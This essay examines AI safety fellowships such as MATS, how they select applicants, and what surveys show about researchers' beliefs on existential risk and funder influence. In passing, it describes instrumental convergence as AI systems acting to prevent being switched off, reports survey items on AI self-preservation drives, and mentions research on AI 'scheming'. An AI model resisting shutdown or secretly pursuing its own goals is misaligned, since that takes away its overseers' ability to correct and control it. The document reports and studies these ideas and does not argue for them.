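| Fellowship | Format | How it differs from MATS |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Remote, part-time | No stipend; about 300 people in one 2025 round |
| ARENA | Five weeks in London | Teaches machine learning engineering |
| Astra | About six months in the Bay Area | Has had a track for future fieldbuilders |
| ERA | Based in Cambridge, England | A separate programme with its own research managers and speakers |
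| Anthropic Fellows | Six months in San Francisco | An AI company runs it and pays $2,100 a week |

The details for ARENA and Anthropic come from Longterm Wiki, an aggregator whose figures may be out of date. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes by how prepared an applicant should be, largely by intuition, and puts MATS in the most advanced group. Many people therefore do an easier programme first. On ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page, one former fellow says advice from a research manager, visiting speakers and other fellows helped a project reach people at leading AI companies.

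Longterm Wiki also reports that Anthropic hired more than 40% of its fellows full time. If so, the fellowship also serves as a long job interview, and fellows who want to be hired have a reason to choose research the company values. OpenAI gives its fellows computing power but no access to its internal systems, according to Postbot Blog's *OpenAI Safety Fellowship*, a secondary account.

### How many people get in

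Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, close to the estimate by Kairos and Constellation. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to her own count, which she had not yet published. Many also take fewer people than they have room for. She worries that staff with thousands of applications to read have little time for each, and may lose promising people for "quite random reasons". Żurek herself went through Astra's fieldbuilding track, which brought her to the Bay Area, gave her a mentor and let her spend six months on her professional development.

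A 3% acceptance rate makes the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same five fellowships, each with 30 places. Each fellowship accepts 3% of them, but if nobody takes two places, 150 people, or 15%, get in.

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS said it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The rate rose to about 5.5% for summer 2026. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows, which at 4.3% implies about 2,300 applicants, slightly more than for summer 2026. The two applicant counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that the steep growth in applications to MATS's summer programme may have levelled off.

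Applying also takes time, which filters people out before anyone reads their answers. MATS estimates one to two hours for the general application. One unsuccessful applicant for winter 2026 recorded spending 22 hours (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025): four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a trial task. Someone with a full-time job or small children may give up long before 22 hours, however worried they are about AI.

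### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed account of how MATS selects fellows is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 unsigned analyses dated 10 May 2026 and posted on a generic web host. It looks like internal work, because it uses applicants' scores and mentors' ratings that normally only MATS would hold, and it recommends changes to MATS's next round. MATS's *Summer 2026* page confirms some of the outline: 120 fellows, 100 mentors and several stages of admission. MATS also told applicants to expect reference checks, coding tests, trial tasks and interviews. The unsigned analyses are the only source for the detailed scores.

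According to those analyses, selection had three stages:

1. About 2,200 people described their background and motivation and chose research tracks, such as empirical work or policy. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.
2. A language model scored the remaining applications against set criteria. About 600 people with the highest scores went on.
3. Those people applied to particular mentors or research groups, which MATS calls streams. Each stream ranked its applicants. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

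In the empirical track, research skill counted for half the score, technical skill for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. If two applicants both earned 80 out of 100 for research, but one had directly relevant experience and the other had distant experience, their research scores would become 80 and 48. Their total scores would then differ by 16 points if they matched on everything else. MATS says it looks for talented people whom traditional routes overlook, including researchers new to machine learning, but this formula makes it harder for them to reach a mentor.

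The scores only weakly predict how well people go on to do. In three earlier cohorts, applicants with better coding test results were more likely to get in, but the results had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This is partly because mentors rate only the people MATS admits, most of whom did well on the test, so their scores vary little. But in the same analysis, all the information in an application explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Some of the people MATS rejected would probably have done as well as those it admitted.

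Neel Nanda chooses his fellows separately. His advertisement for the same summer, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), went out on DMANET, a mailing list for discrete mathematics and algorithms. He planned to invite about 32 people to a five-week online trial and then keep some of them for the full programme. The trial lets him judge applicants by how they do research, but only people who can spare five weeks can take part.

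### The risk-ranking score

Applicants for summer 2026 also put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on how closely their order matched a reference order. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, one of the unsigned analyses, explains that MATS cares whether applicants are working on AI safety "for the right reasons". It divides the applicants into fifths by score and reports how many in each fifth were ranked by at least one stream, the last step before an offer.

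| Fifth of applicants | Number of people | Mean score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants in the highest fifth of scores were about four times as likely to be on a mentor's list as those in the lowest fifth. Across all applicants, the score had an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.646. This means that a randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time, counting a tie as half. A useless score would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one would have an AUC of 1. The score therefore partly predicts who gets ranked, but many applicants with low scores are ranked when others with higher scores are not.

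The table also shows how much selection could change the group's average view. Multiplying each fifth's size by its percentage gives about 17, 23, 37, 47 and 64 ranked applicants, or 188 in all. If the ranked people in each fifth had that fifth's mean score, ranked applicants averaged about 77, compared with about 69 for all applicants. The ranked group therefore matched the reference order more closely by about eight points, although nobody had changed their mind. A researcher who surveyed only the new fellows would see the higher figure and might credit it to MATS's teaching, which had not yet begun.

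The eight points don't prove that MATS picked people for their views. Someone who has read widely about AI safety may put the risks in the expected order and also propose a better project, and a mentor might care only about the project. The analysis does call the question "a cheap and effective screen" and recommends keeping it. It also claims that most of the effect comes from the early stages, before mentors rank anyone, but its evidence for this is weak. Among people in the empirical track who reached the third stage, the AUC was 0.612, and the margins of error for the two figures overlap. Mentors may have favoured people with high scores almost as much as the early screening did. That group also contains 791 people, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 600 who supposedly reached that stage.

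The score does not measure agreement with funders. A person could rank the risks in the reference order while thinking all of them unlikely, or while opposing every research agenda that MATS's funders support. Applicants could also guess which order MATS wanted and give it.

### Past programmes and referees

Applicants who listed more kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, were barely more likely to succeed. The AUC for the number listed was 0.525, where 0.5 is chance. Length of involvement was a slightly better predictor, at 0.597, but only 1,235 applicants gave a usable answer. Counting activities treats a weekend course and a year of research as equal, so it is a poor test of whether experience matters.

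Knowing someone in the field helped more. According to *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of everyone else. But the second group includes 412 people with no usable referee, many of whom MATS had screened out before they had to name one. Streams ranked only three of them, and excluding all 412 raises the comparison rate to about 8.9%. Applicants with a referee from the field were still roughly twice as likely to be ranked, though part of that may be because better researchers find it easier to get such a referee.

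An applicant without contacts may therefore gain more from one mentor who knows her work than from a long list of courses. She could meet that mentor through SPAR and then apply to MATS again. In the analysis, people who reapplied did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them passed the early stages. The invented student Ines got in on her second attempt, after SPAR. In a case like hers, it would be hard to tell whether she had become a better researcher, found a better referee or learned how to answer the application form.

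### How mentors set the topics

MATS chooses mentors before it chooses fellows, which largely determines what the fellows can work on. Kidd told Haimes that he had tried to learn how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions and copy the process. He formed a mentor selection committee from the same experts Open Philanthropy consulted, and MATS still uses it. Open Philanthropy liked the system and gave MATS more money.

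Haimes saw this as a warning sign. Kidd replied that MATS had discussed research topics with the funder much more in its early days, but had not consulted it about mentors for at least two and a half years. He thought other funders had been more selective about the research they wanted MATS to support. Even so, a committee of a funder's advisers will tend to favour research they like, whether or not anyone at the funder sees the list.

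For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be MATS mentors and 57 took part. The choice of mentors matters because fellows' research can concentrate on one topic. In winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' final presentations featured interpretability research. Mentors most commonly shaped their fellows' projects, though some assigned a topic or offered a list. The 52% figure therefore reflects the interests of the mentors MATS picked at least as much as those of the fellows. MATS thought interpretability had become too dominant and planned to reduce its share.

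Mentors also want different kinds of people. The 2026 analysis found that interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skill, while control streams gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. In the 2025 LessWrong discussion, one mentor complained that most projects at a recent MATS poster session looked shallow. He thought fellows' careers benefited most from results they could show, even when their mentors wanted them to think carefully. He had started choosing people who would be happy to just sit and think. An applicant with no technical background replied that it had been extremely hard to find a mentor who offered that.

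### Whether fellows need to believe in the danger

The LessWrong discussion began when Kidd claimed that MATS had been getting better fellows every year. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought it obvious that the typical fellow had become worse. He claimed that by the end of the programme, half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, and their eyes glazed over when he raised AI strategy. He conceded that they might be better machine learning researchers, but thought they would contribute less to the field. He was especially pessimistic about recruiting people who didn't seem to care deeply about existential risk.

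MATS replied that the claim about half the fellows was incorrect, judging from personal experience, but it accepted much of the rest. It said the average fellow probably spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, and it thought this was good. More and more of its mentors cared mainly about whether someone could carry out research. MATS had often tried to run strategy workshops and reading groups, but fellows showed little interest. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow attended four of seven weekly strategy discussions, and about half the fellows would have preferred fewer.

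Simon Lermen, a fellow in both 2023 and 2025, partly agreed with Habryka. In 2025 he had met some fellows who had no particular concern about existential risk or had apparently never thought about it. He considered people who were strongly focused on the risk an exception in both cohorts, though he believed most fellows were very concerned about it. When he polled his 2025 cohort, a significant minority seemed to have preordered Yudkowsky's book on the subject. He also remembered having to take an introductory safety course before the 2023 programme but not before the 2025 one.

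All three relied mostly on the people they happened to meet. Habryka may have talked to fellows about strategy more than their own mentors did, and a fellow who looked bored might just have been tired of the question. MATS had an obvious reason to defend its fellows. The risk-ranking question can't settle the matter, because someone could rank the risks as expected without being able to explain any of them. Lermen proposed a short written test on the basic arguments, without internet access or a language model. Another participant thought applicants could easily prepare for such questions. MATS could avoid this by testing people only after admitting them, when they would have much less reason to prepare.

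Some people rejected the assumption that fellows need to believe in the danger. One argued that a person can do excellent work that reduces existential risk without believing in it, for example by building software for alignment researchers. On this view, senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so they mostly need skilled people to run experiments. A critic answered that someone who didn't care about the risk would take the best-paid job available, which was unlikely to be building tools for alignment researchers. People can also be motivated by curiosity and pride in good work, but the critic replied that building more powerful AI would satisfy those motives too.

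The two sides are partly arguing about different periods in a fellow's career. Her beliefs matter little to whether she can finish a ten-week project that her mentor designed, but they could matter a great deal when she later decides for herself whether to accept a job making AI systems more capable. If Habryka is even partly right, some fellows are doing the research that funders want without sharing the fear that leads funders to pay for it. MATS would then select less for belief in existential risk, and more for technical skill, than its reputation suggests.

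### What fellows do afterwards

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, including the 29% who were doing so independently. Some of the independent researchers may have been living on short-term grants while looking for jobs.

A 46% response rate implies about 157 former fellows, of whom about 56 said they were doing this work. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who had left the field probably had less reason to answer. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, a later follow-up of the smaller group of fellows who had received an extension, reports that 61% of them were working full time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some related work.

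More recently, MATS reported that 80% of its pre-2025 fellows were working in AI safety or security. Its 2025 survey is of limited use because respondents chose to take part and MATS gives no response rate. For the newest cohort, the results list 94% of respondents under AI safety organisations and 100% under leading AI companies. Hardly anyone holds both kinds of job at once, so at least one of those figures can't simply be the share of respondents who work there.

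Clay looked beyond MATS in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, collecting more than 600 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships. The profiles also suggest that about 80% stayed in the field, but he estimates that he found only a third to a half of all former fellows. Someone who left for an unrelated job may not list an old fellowship. About a fifth of those he found had done more than one fellowship, so fellowships, like career advisers, can share credit for the same person.

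Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have done MATS without any stipend. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator, sees this as a sign that many were already determined to do the work. She audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and that only two gave response rates for the surveys behind their results. She thinks MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as the effect of the programme.

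Kidd answers that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster. He defended this aim in an older comment, arguing that training a researcher takes a long time and that many people drop out along the way. He points to cases where MATS appears to have mattered more, such as the founding of Apollo Research. He adds that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed studies of MATS's impact, but the funder has never published them. If MATS mostly speeds up people who were already entering the field, most fellows probably took AI risk seriously before they applied, and the programme can explain little of that belief.

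As with advising calls, a fairer test would compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed, and Thomas-Walters proposes one. Because scores predict later performance so poorly, the two groups should be much alike, and a large difference in their careers would be good evidence that the fellowship caused it. About 63 people on the MATS waiting list for summer 2026 could serve as the second group. Because this group is small and some of its members will get places at other fellowships, she suggests pooling several programmes.

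One commenter wanted MATS to choose among its best applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that AGI may be only a few years away, and that taking slightly weaker fellows now could do serious harm. That objection doesn't apply to checking where the people on the waiting list ended up eighteen months later.

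## What entrants believe about existential risk

To learn what recruits believed before they joined AI safety, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions at least three times: before they first heard of the field, when they entered it and several years later. They would also need to survey people who heard the same arguments but went into other work. Each possible cause of agreement would then produce a different pattern. Under self-selection, future recruits would be more worried than their classmates before they heard of the field. Persuasion would raise their estimates of the risk between first contact and entry. If mentors prefer worried applicants, the people they accept would already be more worried when they applied than the people they reject. If people adjust their stated views to suit a funder, those views would change around the time they ask for money, whether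 or not their private opinions did.

Such a study would be expensive. If one student in a thousand eventually joins the field, researchers would have to question 100,000 students to include 100 future recruits. The main surveys instead question people once, after they have joined, and sometimes compare them with other AI researchers. These comparisons can show that the two groups differ now, but not whether they differed before anyone joined. MATS asks its risk-ranking question earlier, when people apply, but by then they have already found the field.

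### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. One person wrote 2% and another 96%.

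A second survey, published the same year, covered much of the same network and got far lower estimates. Its 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its definition also included deliberate misuse, which should have raised the answers. The mix of respondents probably explains part of the gap. In the first survey, five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, and those five gave an average of 80%. In the second, only one of 43 worked there. The second survey also had respondents choose from set answers, 14 of them below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal.

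Some people also hesitate to say what they think. One researcher who commented on the results had felt uneasy filling in an earlier survey, because they were about to write 65% and expected respected colleagues to write 10%. They gave their real estimate, partly because they believed the survey was anonymous. But they had twice caught themselves giving lower estimates than usual when talking to people whom a high number might put off. Surveys that aren't anonymous could therefore understate worry, at least among people who fear sounding like cranks.

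More recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs as a small meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The question did not mention AI, so the estimates also cover pandemics and nuclear war. Only 59 attendees allowed the organisers to publish their answers.

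AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers at large. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Kestin and Soares, who adapted one of the questions for their Harvard poll, report that 1,321 of those surveyed answered that question. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the main figures.

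| Group | When | People in the survey | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at AI safety organisations and AI companies | May 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI doesn't do what its deployers want | 30% | 40% |
| A wider group of existential risk researchers | Published 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
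| AI authors | 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 5% | 16% |
| AI authors | December 2024 | 1,580 | The same | 10% | 18% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority in every group gives very high estimates. People inside the field seem more worried than AI authors, but the groups overlap a lot. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of its 2024 question, 26% of the 1,489 people who answered gave an estimate of at least 25%, which was the median at the summit. That is about 390 people, drawn from authors who published at six venues in a single year. In its 2025 count, 80,000 Hours found only about 600 people in technical safety work. Some of the 390 may be among them, but many people who think a catastrophe is fairly likely evidently work on something else, so a high estimate alone doesn't explain why somebody changes career.

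Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the AI Impacts survey replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts also thinks its sample underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from.

Critics also object to the question. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that it encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and distracts from more urgent harms. Grace replies that there should be at least one survey on whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

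Answers are very different when the question is open-ended. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of AI researchers in summer 2024 to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment or control. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). In the same survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers.

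Both results can be right. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name fraud as her main worry, because fraud is already happening and she can picture it. But the open-ended question is more relevant to recruitment, because someone who moves into AI safety usually has to think the danger is worth devoting her career to. AI researchers who rank extinction as their top concern are much rarer than those who think it possible.

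### Whether knowing the arguments makes people worried

One explanation for the difference is that most AI researchers have never studied the case for AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by asking 111 AI experts what they believed and how well they knew certain terms from AI safety and machine learning. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He also wrote to fellows at ERA, the Cambridge programme where he was a fellow, and they made up most of the safety researchers in his sample.

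One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any goal. A system built to prove theorems and another built to run a factory would both fail if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. Field found that 21% of the experts knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. In his abstract, he overstates their unfamiliarity by saying that only 21% had heard of it.

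About 77% of the experts nonetheless agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

The table gives the average answers to some of Field's statements, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement.

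| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

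The groups nearly agree that advanced systems will come to protect themselves. They differ much more on whether people could switch such systems off and whether today's methods will lead to AGI. An academic could therefore accept one of the best-known premises of the argument and still expect no disaster, because she thinks such systems are far off or easy to stop. The averages for safety researchers should be treated with caution because they appear to come from just seven people. All nine that Field gives are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places.

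Experts who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, but the relationship is weak. The correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. In a sample of this size, a handful of safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risk, could produce much of that correlation.

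Worry about AI risk could also lead people to learn terms like "instrumental convergence", rather than the reverse. People mostly meet these terms in books, essays and courses about AI risk, which those who already worry are more likely to finish. An analysis of AI Impacts' 2022 survey has the same weakness. It found that researchers who had thought a great deal about human-level AI were more worried about it and more eager for society to invest in safety research, but they may have thought about it so much because they were already worried.

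Field tried to separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned each participant a short text: a summary of alignment fears by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a passage from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance, and very different texts drew similar reactions. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, Russell's readers should have become noticeably more worried than *Wired*'s.

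This counts against the simplest version of Field's explanation, that sceptics only need to hear the case. It doesn't refute the idea that long study changes minds, because the reading took less than five minutes. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### How far argument moves people

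In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. Only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Some thought the problem was real, some thought it would matter only in the distant future, and others didn't believe in it. Some had already tried to work on it, while others felt unqualified. When Gates followed up months later, about half of those who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only about 15% said they had done anything new at work because of it. Some may have overstated the effect because they were reporting it to the person who had interviewed them.

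Gates's results suggest that one conversation can affect a researcher's beliefs without affecting her actions, so a programme that persuades many people may still recruit very few. In the interviews, researchers who were new to the argument reacted in many different ways, so a group of newcomers who all seem to agree has probably been selected in some way.

People who already have firm opinions appear much harder to persuade. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people, including experts on AI or other threats and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. After months of making forecasts and debating them in teams, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median expert at 3%. The debate had hardly narrowed the gap between the two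 groups. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates still ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

The institute then studied why people disagreed. It chose 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, and had them search together for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, and neither group moved far towards the other. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of AI having severely bad effects on humanity in that time at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm might come.

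These were established adults, and the institute had picked the 22 because they disagreed. Recruits are different, since the median respondent to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey first encountered effective altruism or related ideas at 20. At the 2026 Harvard talk, the people who had heard least about the subject changed their estimates most. If persuasion contributes much to the field's agreement, it probably does so when people first encounter the arguments.

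### Timing, strategy and agendas

AI safety researchers agree more closely about when AGI will arrive than about how dangerous it will be. The 2026 summit's organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median attendee thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2033, and the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The middle half of estimates for the risk of extinction or disempowerment ran from 14% to 50%. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation between arrival year and risk was only −0.25.

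Published AI researchers expect a longer wait than respondents at the summit. According to Portfolio, those surveyed in December 2024 put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 in the previous year's survey. Part of the difference from the summit comes from the stricter definition and the earlier date of the survey. The wording of the question matters even more. When asked when AI could automate every occupation, the same researchers gave 2098.

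People in the field also misjudge each other's views. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of them found through posts on LessWrong. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but guessed that the alignment community as a whole did.

The MIRI researcher who ran the 2021 survey had also overestimated how alarmed his colleagues were. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would see more than a 10% chance that a failure of technical safety research would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description answered above 10% on the survey question closest to his prediction. Newcomers who copy what they think is the common view may therefore adopt one that most of the field doesn't hold.

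Researchers agree more easily about precautions than about other parts of strategy. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices for companies developing AGI. On average, they agreed with each of the 50, and 98% supported testing models for dangerous capabilities and having outsiders audit them. But people can support an audit for many reasons, including fear of fraud or bias, so these results show little about whether they share a view of existential risk.

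Slowing AI development is more contentious, though it has support well beyond the field. Berg and colleagues report that roughly two-thirds of alignment researchers seemed to favour pausing or slowing it in 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. If those figures are roughly comparable, support for a slowdown is no longer a reliable sign that someone came through the AI safety network.

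Summit attendees disagreed about which dangers need more money and people. Most (43 of 59) wanted more effort on preventing a person or group from using AI to seize power. Attendees as a whole leaned slightly towards less work on preventing AI systems from seizing power for themselves, the danger that originally defined the field. But those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on it, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards less. Some may have assumed a fixed budget, while others may have wanted more for every danger.

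The leaders also chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. They were judging where extra resources would help most, so the low ranking doesn't mean they think technical work is useless. Still, a student on one of the many research fellowships may share the leaders' fear while preparing for work that few leaders place among the areas most in need of more support.

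Researchers also disagree about research agendas, though they know roughly what the majority thinks. In the 2024 survey, alignment researchers were most enthusiastic about interpretability and "evals" (tests of what AI models can do or are inclined to do) and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, and they predicted this ranking accurately. They generally disagreed that current research was on track to solve alignment or covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues work at AE Studio, which pursues neglected approaches to alignment, so this finding supports their own strategy. Still, it suggests that researchers can agree on which agendas are most promising without having much confidence in any of them.

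### How closed the field is

Transformer argues that this disagreement takes place within a narrow circle. Many researchers in the Bay Area and London work, live and socialise with one another, and they often publish on LessWrong without outside review. The article warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth and that research may gather around a few ideas. It quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper raises the concern that worried researchers will read too much into their experiments, and notes that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers claiming to have found scheming.

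The article gives interpretability as an example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the prominent Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for one branch of it misguided, and blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods because they ignore the usual academic venues. But Hendrycks is himself an insider, and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work in this area, so people in the field do reject a popular agenda, even if fashion helped it spread.

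In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. They collected papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keyword lists, then a language model, to find 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper.

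Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side, safety or ethics. If people chose partners at random from two groups of similar size, the figure would be about half. Safety and ethics authors were also harder to connect through chains of shared co-authors. Chains of up to five steps linked 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

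Their claim that a tiny elite holds the two sides together is less convincing. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but also on 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people are connected to many others, rather than from anything specific to safety and ethics. The camps are also not completely closed, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists.

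Co-authorship is also weak evidence of what people believe. People write papers with others who have the same skills, so specialists in vision and language might look just as separate. Many of the researchers labelled "safety" may work on making models robust and have no opinion on extinction. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where people from the recruiting network publish much of their work. It is good evidence that the two research communities seldom work together, but it can't show that the members of either share the same beliefs.

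A researcher in the field also complained of narrowness after the 2026 summit. He said the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a certain outlook, given them widely read memos arguing for it, and then presented their survey answers as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser accepted part of the criticism but replied that the memos had probably influenced guests less than the researcher supposed, since many had already thought about these questions. Another commenter proposed judging such a meeting by whether the sharpest critics of the majority view were invited.

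The label "AI safety" also sorts people by belief. As another reader of the summit's results pointed out, people who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Surveys of AI safety researchers mostly leave them out, so some of the agreement about existential risk in those surveys would exist even if courses had persuaded no one and fellowships had turned no one away.

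## Whether agreement with funders precedes the first grant

Researchers who depend on AI safety grants seem mostly to agree with the foundations that fund them about how dangerous AI could be. A critic may suspect that they say what their funders want to hear. The usual answer is that grantees held these views before they applied, so their agreement isn't evidence of pressure.

Agreement with a funder before the first grant doesn't rule out the funder's influence. A researcher may well have feared AI for years before her first grant, but if the foundation also paid for the website and the course that introduced her to the subject, its money may have helped form her opinion.

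### Dividing the gap

Suppose grantees rate their agreement with a funder at 80 out of 100 on average, while outsiders of similar age and training who do other work average 40. Self-selection adds to this 40-point gap if people who already agree are more likely to enter the field and stay. Gatekeeping adds to it if programmes and funders prefer applicants who agree, and belief formation does so if courses, mentors and friends change people's minds. Funder adjustment adds to it if people change what they say or think because their income depends on the funder.

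To separate these parts, researchers would need five averages. Let O be the average for outsiders. E is the average for everyone who enters the routes and perseveres, taken before they have read or attended anything. A is the starting view of those entrants whom programmes and the funder eventually accept. P is what the accepted people privately think just before they first apply for a grant, and S is what they say as grantees. Then

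S − O = (E − O) + (A − E) + (P − A) + (S − P)

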